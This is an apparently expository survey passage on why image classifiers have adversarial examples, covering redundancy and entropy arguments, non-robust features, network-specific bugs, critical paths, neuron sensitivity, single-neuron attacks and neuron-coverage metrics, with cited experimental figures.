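A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Let X be a random input, Y its correct label, and T(X) the features that the network passes to its final decision step. The features are sufficient if they keep everything that the input reveals about the label. Among all sufficient sets of features, Tmin(X) is the one with the lowest entropy. The redundancy of the network's features is the difference:

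R = H(T(X)) − H(Tmin(X)).

In the simple equality network, the features are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. If x₁ and x₂ are fair coin tosses, the "both on" and "both off" neurons each fire a quarter of the time, and half the time neither fires. The entropy of the features is ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 1.5 bits. The answer, equal or unequal, takes only 1 bit, so R is 0.5. The extra half bit records whether two equal inputs are both on or both off, which isn't needed to determine whether they are equal.

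According to the paper's Theorem 1, sufficient features are not minimal if the classifier has adversarial examples. On this account, adversarial examples can exist only if R is above zero.

### What the theorem leaves out

Even if redundancy is necessary for adversarial examples, it isn't sufficient. For example, the equality network has a redundancy of 0.5 bits but never gives a wrong answer as long as it ignores x₃. So reducing the redundancy R to zero might remove adversarial examples, but we can't tell from a positive R whether a network has any.

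Almost every real network meets the condition. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images for each of its ten labels. If a network computes at least slightly different features for every image, recording the features takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, while recording the label takes about 3.3 bits, so R is about 10 bits. The same calculation applies to an adversarially trained network, so the condition can't distinguish resistant networks from fragile ones.

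R also doesn't measure the number of surplus neurons. An exact copy of a neuron adds no entropy to a layer, because the original's output determines the copy's. The same is true of a neuron that is a weighted sum of others. A neuron that is always zero on ordinary data adds no entropy either, because its value is never in doubt. Copying every neuron in a layer would therefore double its width without changing R.

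The proof has a more serious problem. It builds a second set of features, T', by giving each adversarial input the features of some ordinary input. The algebra shows only that the entropy H(T) is at least as large as H(T'), but the last line concludes that it is strictly larger. The strict inequality requires adversarial inputs to occur in the data with positive probability. If they never occur, the two entropies are equal. Real adversarial images come from a deliberate search, and there is practically no chance of a camera producing one.

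The two-input classifier from the previous section, whose score was 2x₁ − 1 + 50 · max(0, x₁ − x₂), shows the problem. Its features are x₁ and the neuron's output. Suppose the two ordinary inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are equally likely. Their features are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so recording either the features or the label takes 1 bit. R is therefore zero, yet a tiny change to the input (0, 0) flips the answer. As stated, the theorem rules out the kind of neuron that the redundancy claim is about.

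The proof also assumes that T' is sufficient, although T' may give an altered cat the features of a dog and so lose information about the label. The paper's definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the correct label to stay the same, so two inputs on either side of a perfectly placed boundary would count. One step relies on x log x always increasing, which is false for x below about 0.37, but the inequality it needs still holds because merging outcomes can never raise entropy.

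A weaker version of the theorem does hold. Suppose that the input determines the correct label, that an adversarial input and its original have the same correct label, and that both occur with positive probability. The classifier labels them differently, so their features must differ. The features therefore take at least two values for one correct label, so they contain more information than the label and aren't minimal. This shows only that a network that distinguishes two images of the same class has more information than it needs.

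### Are adversarial images more complex?

Wang, Friedland and colleagues also tested the idea that adversarial images contain more irrelevant bits than clean ones. They took a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, fixed randomly chosen weights at zero, and searched for the fewest remaining weights with which the network could still memorise a set of MNIST digits to a given accuracy. The network always needed more weights for adversarial digits than for clean ones.

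One would expect this if adversarial changes add patterns that vary from image to image. But random noise also adds such patterns, as an appendix to the paper notes, and random noise is a far weaker attack. Extra complexity therefore can't explain why adversarial examples work.

The compression results support the same conclusion. When the researchers compressed CIFAR-10 images at a low quality setting, clean images averaged 741.36 bytes and fast-gradient-sign images averaged 872.40. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, averaged 741.56. An attack can evidently succeed while barely increasing the compressed file size.

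In a further experiment, they retrained networks with different proportions of adversarial examples. As accuracy on attacked images rose, the entropy of the last layer's features on those images fell. This agrees with the theory, but adversarial training changes many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show that lower entropy caused the improvement.

The paper recommends cutting redundancy before the data reach the network, for instance by lossy compression. It also suggests that hand-designed features previously limited redundancy, and that adversarial examples came to light with deep learning because people stopped using such features. The PDF detectors fit this explanation poorly, since a feature such as "has a long comment section" looks hand-designed.

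### Exploited features that predict the label

The exploited features discussed so far have been irrelevant. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that attackers often exploit features that predict the label well, even though people can't see them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is

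- useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label
- robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes y · f(x + d) as small as the size limit on d allows.

Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.3 and that an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The feature is useful on ordinary data, but under attack its average is −0.2, so it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label and does not penalise features that an attacker can flip.

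To test whether real attacks exploit such features, they built a new training set. For each training image, they picked a different label as a target and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the altered image under the target label. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

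They chose the targets at random in one set and by a fixed rule in the other. Under that rule, for example, every cat gets the label "deer". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
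| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the most informative result. A network that had learned what cats look like from this training set would call every clean cat a deer and get almost every image wrong, while random guessing would score 10%. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds in normal photographs.

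Suppose attacks worked by activating neurons that are inactive on ordinary images. The altered images would then contain a pattern that never appears in clean ones. A new network trained on the altered images might learn the pattern, but this wouldn't help it classify clean images. In the two-input example, a classifier trained on the altered inputs could learn to use x₁ − x₂, which is zero for both ordinary inputs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument about any feature that does not help on natural images. So the result is evidence against the use step, at least for neurons that are inactive on ordinary data. It doesn't show that predictive features account for the whole effect of an attack, because a network can learn from a signal that is only part of the alteration.

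The random-label set has a possible flaw. If an attacker pushes an image towards "cat", the push may make the image slightly more cat-like in a way that people could recognise if it were stronger. With random labels, nothing in the original images counteracts this hint. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such hints could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on the random-label set. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the visible content of each image points firmly to a wrong label, and a faint hint can't outweigh it.

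### Shared features and the puzzle of transfer

The redundancy claim did not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Predictive features could explain it, because they are in the data and different networks are therefore likely to learn them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on the altered images with fixed-rule labels. The kinds that did best on the clean test were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This is some of the evidence that was missing earlier that separate networks pick up the same incidental patterns, but it suggests that these patterns help with the task.

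They also tried to filter non-robust features out of the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same last-layer features for both. They gave the new image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced networks with some resistance to attack. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that having more weights than necessary isn't enough to make a network vulnerable whatever the data, because networks just as large became resistant when the data changed.

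The resistance they gained depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With a limit of 3/255 on each pixel, the network trained on filtered images had an adversarial accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. At the standard limit of 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained adversarially. The researchers found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, apparently because filtered images still contain them. The data matter a great deal, but changing them has not produced a network that resists attacks of the usual strength.

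### Attacks that exploit no predictive feature

Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples may have other causes as well, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows how to make some that do. He trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data as the target network f. His attack then looks for an altered image x' that makes the following sum small:

L(f, x', target label) + the average of L(fᵢ, x', correct label) over the ten extra networks.

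The first term pushes f towards the wrong label. The second keeps the other networks right, which stops the attack from using any feature that they share with f. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, using the fixed rule. For a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he reports:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
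| After training on altered images: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on altered images: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The shifted labels in the last row follow the fixed rule, so a clean cat is labeled "deer". A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and it learned nothing useful from the alterations. His attack is almost as successful against its target network as the standard one, so that network must have weaknesses that are specific to it and unrelated to predicting the label. Surplus neurons could be one source of these weaknesses, but Nakkiran didn't look inside the network in this experiment.

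Nakkiran's second example is closer to the idea of unneeded decision logic. Each image is entirely white or entirely black, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. With pixel values of 1 for white and −1 for black, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data. He kept training it until it fitted 99.9% of the images, including those with wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image.

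To fit a white image labelled "black", a network has to change its answer over a very short distance, and the logic that does this is useless for the task. Engstrom and colleagues accept the example but point out that the weakness disappears if there are no wrong labels or the network doesn't overfit. The weakness therefore requires both spare capacity and something to memorise. Nobody has identified particular neurons that do the memorising in this network, and any such neurons wouldn't necessarily be redundant, because removing them could undo the fit to the mislabelled images.

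Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. He argues that for any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data, so non-robust features are everywhere under this definition. In the two-input classifier, for example, the full score equals 2x₁ − 1 on both ordinary inputs, so it predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can flip it with a tiny change. The score therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from x₁ and all of its fragility from the idle neuron. The definition doesn't distinguish this case from a fragile pattern that really does predict the label. The relabelling experiment carries more weight because it does distinguish them.

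### Unneeded by people or useless for prediction

An "unneeded" feature may be one that predicts the label but that people don't need, or one that is useless for prediction. The input x₃ in the equality network is useless for prediction. In the illustration by Wang, Gao and Qi, the extra feature rises and falls with the needed one, so it predicts the label, and they call it unnecessary only because the judge can do without it. Their theory would apply equally well to most of the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

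The difference matters in practice for the claim about neurons, because a neuron that carries a predictive feature normally adds to the network's accuracy. A test for removable neurons would therefore tend to keep it, and attackers could still use it. The exception is a feature whose prediction duplicates that of other features. In the classifier with score s + 3z, deleting z leaves both ordinary answers correct and prevents the attack.

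On real images, the fragile features do seem to improve accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, while the normally trained network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.3% correctly. The networks and training differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much accuracy a network loses by giving up such features.

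### How often attacks use each kind

Crawford and colleagues measured how many successful attacks fall into each group. For every network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the outputs of these four. They then measured how much this average output differed between the original image and its adversarial version, and divided that by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the alteration affects the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class. A score near 0 means it barely affects them, and Crawford and colleagues call such an adversarial example a bug.

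The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that scored below 0.10, for ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much.

| Limit per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
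| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

When the limit on the perturbation is very small, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit weaknesses specific to that network. At a limit of 8/255, almost none do, because the attack follows the gradient and alters features that all the networks share once the limit is large enough to allow it.

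Simple changes to an image also usually remove the bugs' effect. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured images from a non-transferring attack like Nakkiran's, 85.7% went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images.

If surplus neurons arise by accident and differ from one network to the next, attacks that depend on them should be classified as bugs. These figures suggest that such neurons would matter for the weakest attacks and hardly at all at the usual strength. But if training on the same data tends to produce the same surplus neurons every time, attacks through them would transfer and get high scores, so the method would not identify them as bugs. The scores separate weaknesses that networks share from those specific to one network, and only the relabelling experiment shows whether the shared ones predict anything.

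### Later doubts about usefulness

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical data, so they are not limited to everyday photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features misleading the standard networks. A feature that is right on average can therefore cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only in supervised training, where a network learns from labelled examples. If so, their usefulness depends on how people set the task as well as on the data. Gorton and Lewis propose a different cause of adversarial examples, superposition, in which features overlap because a network has too few dimensions for them.

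Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, return to the mismatch between people and classifiers that Wang, Gao and Qi described, and try to measure its size. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned each image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. Then they estimated in how many dimensions the resulting images vary:

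effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region of images assigned to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a single class had about 10. On this view, a network accepts variation in thousands of directions that natural images of the class hardly use, rather than in one unneeded feature as in the two-dimensional example, so almost any image lies close to the region of almost any class. Across 18 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

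The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the method itself produces part of it. If a class region lies close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it started, so the collected images vary in nearly as many dimensions as the noise does, regardless of the region's shape. A high dimension may therefore be another sign that the network is easy to push into the wrong class, and it doesn't show which features or neurons are responsible.

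## Which neurons adversarial inputs use

To test whether adversarial inputs use redundant neurons, researchers have to look inside a network while it processes an adversarial image. They can then compare the neurons behind the wrong answer with those behind ordinary answers. Some have traced the paths through the network that lead to an answer, and others have measured or overwritten the outputs of single neurons. Software engineers came to a similar question through program testing, where code that no test has run may contain errors.

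### Two ways to extract a critical path

A critical path is the small set of neurons and connections that suffices to reproduce the network's answer on a given input. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, find it by searching for the smallest set that works. Write p(x) for the network's output on an image x, and p(x; N) for its output when only the neurons in the set N contribute. The search minimises

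(p(x) − p(x; N))² + λ · (number of neurons in N).

The first term penalises any change in the answer, the second penalises large sets, and λ sets the balance between them. Real networks have far too many subsets to try one by one, so Cao and colleagues work with feature maps, also called channels, which are groups of neurons that share the same weights and respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. They give each map a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust these weights by gradient descent.

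Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, instead work backwards from the predicted label. Each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes its output times its connecting weight to that label's score. The method ranks these contributions and keeps the fewest that add up to at least a chosen share of the score, normally half. If a score of 10 is the sum of 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the method keeps the 4 and the 3. It then repeats this for each neuron it has kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Qiu and colleagues call the result the effective path.

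They also merged the paths of all training images into one overall path, which contained 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 (a small digit classifier), 20.5% in AlexNet and 22.2% in ResNet-50. The other connections weren't among the main contributors on any training image. They may be surplus, but some could still contribute, because the method ignores up to half of every score.

*NPC* (Xie, Li et al., 2022) tested how much of a network is needed to classify an image. It divided the predicted label's score among the neurons of each layer and selected those with the largest shares. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, one setting selected an average of 17.9% of the neurons per layer. Zeroing these neurons changed the predicted label of every training image, while zeroing all the others changed it for only 0.1% of the images.

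The path varies from image to image, so this doesn't mean that 82% of the neurons are redundant. Xie and colleagues measured the similarity of two paths as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 67.1% for images of the same class and 32.0% for images of different classes. A neuron that plays no part in recognising cats may be essential for recognising trucks, so a neuron would count as redundant only if it were off the path for every ordinary image.

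Not every neuron on a path is necessary by itself. In another CIFAR-10 network, silencing the whole path changed all of the labels, but silencing the most relevant fifth of the neurons on each path changed only 9.1% of them.

### Where the paths of adversarial images differ

Qiu and colleagues compared each image's path with the merged path of the class that the network predicted for it:

overlap = (connections in both paths) / (connections in the image's path)

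For LeNet, the overlap was almost always 1 on normal test digits and usually lower on adversarial ones. For AlexNet on ImageNet, different attacks produced nearly the same pattern of overlap across layers. The gap between normal and adversarial images was widest in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin. Convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns, while each neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole previous layer.

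They then traced a second path from the label with the second-highest score. This time the adversarial images had the higher overlap, because that label is often the one the network gave before the attack.

A detector that combined the two overlaps could tell many adversarial images from normal ones. Qiu and colleagues measured it by the area under the curve, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against attacks that aim for any wrong label, the detector scored 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet, and mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50. The lowest score on ImageNet was 0.82, for an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step.

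*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested this detector alongside two others. The table gives the share of adversarial images each detector caught in a ResNet44 network on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images.

| Attack | Overlap of effective paths | Values of neurons on the effective path | Paths chosen for detection |
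|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 8.3% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.1% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 38.6% | 33.2% | 85.0% |

The second detector picks one neuron at random from each layer of the effective path and checks whether the neurons' output values, rather than their overlap, look normal for the predicted class. The third does the same with neurons that a random search selected for how well they separate normal images from adversarial ones.

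The middle column is the most relevant to the redundancy claim. The effective path contains the neurons that contribute most to ordinary answers, and a detector using their values identified nearly all the images from the first two attacks. Those attacks must therefore disturb neurons that the network relies on, even if they also disturb others. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so the figures don't show how well the detectors would do against an adaptive attack.

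### A different path can run through needed neurons

Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks make use of "the normally inactive path" doesn't establish the redundancy claim, because their overlap measure uses only the path of the predicted class. Suppose an attack makes a network label a panda "monkey". Some panda detectors may still be active and add a little to the monkey score, so the image's path includes connections that monkey pictures hardly use. The overlap is then low, although the network needs all those neurons to recognise pandas. Evidence for the redundancy claim would have to show that adversarial paths leave the overall path, which covers every class.

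Redundancy can also exaggerate the difference between normal and adversarial paths. Cao and colleagues extracted two paths for the same picture of a deer in a six-layer network. Both reproduced the network's answer about equally well, but each contained a different feature map that detected a deer's head. When several maps do the same job, the search picks among them more or less arbitrarily, so two images can have different paths even though the network handles them in much the same way. To limit this, Cao and colleagues extract the paths one after another and penalise each new path for departing from the earlier ones.

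With this correction, a specialist in adversarial attacks used their software to study a panda that ResNet-101 had labelled a guenon monkey. In an early layer, a map that responds to boundaries between black and white did not detect the outline of one of the panda's ears. A later map for round black shapes, such as a panda's ears and eyes, then stayed inactive in that area. A map that detects animals' eyes responded to a spot in the top right corner of the picture, and maps for monkey faces became active in later layers. In a second picture, of a cannon labelled "racket", the network did not detect the wheel, and it detected streaks on the ground as a net and the gun mount as the throat of a racket.

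All these maps serve ordinary functions. In both cases the attack seems to have suppressed detectors for the right class and activated detectors for the wrong one, without needing spare neurons. But these are one person's interpretations of two images he picked himself.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether adversarial paths generally move steadily away from the original class and towards the new one over the last eight layers. In a test with 100 classes, they compared each adversarial image with the image from the new class that had the most similar path. Only 4.2% of these comparisons showed the steady shift. This is a strict criterion, but the orderly switch from panda to monkey may not be typical.

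### Neurons that change most under attack

Instead of tracing paths, one can measure how far each neuron's output moves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define

sensitivity of a neuron = the average of |output on the adversarial image − output on the original|

where the average runs over many pairs of images. They treat each feature map as one neuron.

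One experiment tested whether the sensitive neurons cause the errors by looking at the last hidden layer, where a neuron's contribution to the wrong label is its output times its weight for that label. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution averaged 0.43. Neurons whose outputs change more tend to contribute more to the wrong label, but the relation is loose.

When Zhang and colleagues aimed attacks at ten different labels, the most sensitive neurons in the lower layers were largely the same for every target, while those in the upper layers varied with the target. We would expect this if attacks work through the network's normal detectors, because lower layers detect edges and textures that all classes share.

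The disturbance grows as it passes through the network. With the input perturbation limited to one brightness step out of 255, a neuron's output in an ordinary VGG-16 changed by an average of 0.47 times its original value at the tenth convolutional layer and 1.08 times at the thirteenth. In an adversarially trained copy, the average changes were 0.06 and 0.11 times the original value.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor β below 1. Accuracy on clean images collapsed when β reached about 0.7, which would not have happened if these neurons were inactive on such images. The network could still classify images when they scaled the same number of insensitive neurons by the same factor. So the neurons whose outputs change most under attack are not all redundant, and the network needs many of them to classify clean images.

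At β = 0.95, the network with the weakened sensitive neurons resisted attacks better than the comparison network and had about the same clean accuracy. The advantage disappeared as β fell further. Because the experiment treats the sensitive tenth of neurons as a group, it can't rule out that a few of them are idle.

### Attacks aimed at one neuron

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ask how far a neuron's output would have to move to change the answer. For the last hidden layer this has an exact solution. Let s be the score of the right label and r the score of a rival, and let w_s and w_r be the neuron's weights for the two labels. The necessary change is

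Δ = (s − r) / (w_r − w_s).

If the right label leads by 3 and the weights are w_r = 0.5 and w_s = −0.1, then Δ = 3/0.6 = 5. A small Δ means the neuron is sensitive.

Of the four steps, Δ measures influence but not reach, so unlike the measure of Zhang and colleagues, it can single out a neuron that no attack has ever moved. For example, the idle neuron in the two-input classifier has an outgoing weight of 50, so raising its output by 0.02 would bring the score for (0, 0) from −1 to zero.

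To attack a network, Suri and Evans choose a neuron and calculate the scores the network would give if that neuron alone changed by Δ. They then search for an altered image, within the usual limit on pixel changes, whose scores are close to these. They also run the attack separately on several of the most sensitive neurons and count a success if any attempt works. The table gives success rates for pixel limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

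| Network | Projected gradient descent | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with sensitivity penalty | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

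On the ordinary ImageNet network, an attack that targets a single neuron works nearly as well as one that targets the whole model. On CIFAR-10, the single-neuron attack succeeds only about a third as often as the whole-model attack and needs 16 separate attempts to match it.

The attack doesn't have to work through a single neuron, although the paper's title suggests it does. The search is for an input that produces the target scores, and every neuron is free to move. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, roughly 110 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer hardly vary over the whole dataset, and Suri and Evans think it unlikely that any input could move them by Δ. Attacks aimed at these neurons still found adversarial examples, presumably by reaching the target scores through other neurons.

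These nearly constant neurons are the closest thing in the experiment to dormant ones, and they ranked among the least sensitive. For a given image and rival label, the ranking depends only on how much a neuron's weights for the two labels differ. These neurons must therefore have had similar weights for both labels, so they could do little to favour one over the other and seem to fail the influence step, at least in this layer.

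### Pruning the sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans pruned sensitive neurons in the hope of making a network more robust, but removing the most sensitive 20% from the last hidden layer lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They found no amount of pruning that improved robustness and left a usable classifier, whether or not they had trained the network adversarially. When they removed nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, neither accuracy nor robustness changed much. They suggest redundancy as a possible reason.

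This layer had a large surplus of neurons, and removing it did not make attacks harder, which counts against the redundancy claim. The half that could safely be removed would not have included idle neurons with large outgoing weights, because their small Δ would put them in the sensitive group. But if attacks had relied mainly on those neurons, pruning the sensitive group should have improved robustness, and instead robustness fell slightly. The experiment covers only the last hidden layer, so dangerous idle neurons could still exist in earlier ones.

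Suri and Evans then tried to reduce sensitivity during training by adding a penalty with two parts. The first limits how much a neuron's weight for the right label can differ from its weights for the others, and the second limits any one neuron's share of the score. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 93.0% for ordinary training, and nearly all its neurons were active.

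The reasoning behind the penalty is nearly the opposite of the redundancy claim. Suri and Evans argue that an ideal classifier would have redundant features, each indicating the class independently, so that an attacker couldn't change the answer by altering just one. A network that relies heavily on tyres to recognise vehicles, for instance, might mistake an aeroplane for a car because the aeroplane has wheels.

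Projected gradient descent fooled the penalised network 49.5% of the time, slightly less often than the adversarially trained one (50.7%). This overstates the penalised network's resistance, because the 16-neuron attack fooled it 66.9% of the time. On the other networks, that attack never beat projected gradient descent by more than 0.1 points. The penalty may have made the gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial images made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one, which supports this explanation.

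### Swapping single feature maps

The neurons that an attack changes most may not be the ones that cause the wrong answer. Suppose an attack changes neuron A a lot and neuron B a little, but only B has a large outgoing weight. A will rank as more sensitive, but restoring its normal value would not correct the answer. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) avoid this problem by changing some feature maps and keeping the others fixed, so any change in the answer must come from the maps they changed.

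The experiment runs a clean image and its adversarial version through the network and records the first layer's output for both. It then replaces a few feature maps in the clean output with their adversarial versions and runs the remaining layers on the mixture. It uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

The CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-20, has 16 maps in its first layer. With adversarial images from Auto-PGD, a self-tuning version of projected gradient descent, replacing a single map cut accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing the worst set of three cut it by 98 points, although most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. In a larger network with 32 first-layer maps, trained on a small subset of ImageNet, some sets of four cut accuracy by more than 50 points.

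The result depends strongly on the attack. For the Carlini–Wagner attack and for HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients, accuracy collapsed only when almost all the maps were replaced. The sets of maps that shifted the scores most were nearly the same for all three attacks, but only Auto-PGD disturbed them enough for three maps to determine the network's answer.

The most damaging maps tended to have the largest incoming weights. Large weights amplify noise, but also the content of ordinary images, so there is no reason to think these maps are idle. Coppola and Lee suggest that they may detect patterns that help with the task but are easy to disturb, much like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. They did not test whether the network could do without these maps on clean images. They also expected redundancy to protect the larger network, because an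 attacker would have to corrupt more maps when several carry the same information.

These swaps identify maps that are sufficient to cause an error when corrupted, but they don't show whether the attack needs those maps. Real images may also never produce such a mixture of clean and corrupted maps, so the mismatch itself could cause part of the damage.

The same technique could directly test whether attacks use redundant neurons. An experimenter would list the neurons that are redundant on ordinary data, run an adversarial image through the network, and reset only those neurons to their values on the clean original. The attack would depend on those neurons if this restored the right label, and would work without them if the wrong label remained. Coppola and Lee did not sort the maps by redundancy beforehand, and neither did the studies of paths and sensitivity, so this experiment is still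 missing.

### Rarely active neurons as untested code

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an unnoticed error. By analogy, a neuron that no test input has activated might cause a wrong answer when another input activates it, which is close to the redundancy claim.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. A variant, neuron boundary coverage, counts how often test inputs push neurons' outputs outside their range on the training data.

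Xie and colleagues proposed neuron path coverage because they thought such counts had no clear connection with how a network decides. For each class, they group the critical paths of the training images into a few clusters and merge each cluster into a typical path. They then compare each test input's path with the typical paths of its predicted class, measuring similarity layer by layer. They divide the similarity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, into 200 equal intervals, and path coverage is the share of all intervals that the test inputs fill. An input can therefore raise path coverage by using familiar neurons in an unusual combination.

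They compared the measures by replacing between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 test images with adversarial ones. Path coverage generally rose as they added more adversarial images. Neuron coverage did not always rise, and boundary coverage was the least consistent. If attacks worked by activating neurons that ordinary images leave inactive, both neuron and boundary coverage should have risen steadily. Neuron coverage may have had little room to rise, since a handful of inputs can sometimes activate every neuron. But in that case the network has few inactive neurons for an attacker to use.

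### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the analogy on 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 from scratch on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using designs from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time. For every network, they calculated the coverage that the standard test images achieve and two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest input change that could alter the label. The Lipschitz constant, calculated from the weights, limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

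They used Kendall's τ to compare coverage with robustness. It is the share of network pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Neuron coverage and the CLEVER score had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29. Leaving ties aside, a τ of −0.2 means that the measures rank 60% of pairs in opposite orders and 40% in the same order. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.

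In a network with low coverage, the test images leave many neurons silent. If dormant neurons made networks fragile, these networks should be less robust, and τ should be positive. Instead, the τ values are weakly negative. This doesn't refute the claim, because the networks differ in many ways besides coverage, the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite correlations from the LeNet and VGG families, and neither robustness measure is adversarial accuracy.

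Retraining did not support the analogy any better. Dong and colleagues found that larger gains in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues examined this further with nine networks and four datasets. They divided automatically generated test images into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. The resulting networks did not differ significantly on quality measures based mainly on adversarial examples. They also found fewer errors by searching for inputs that raise coverage than by following the gradient.

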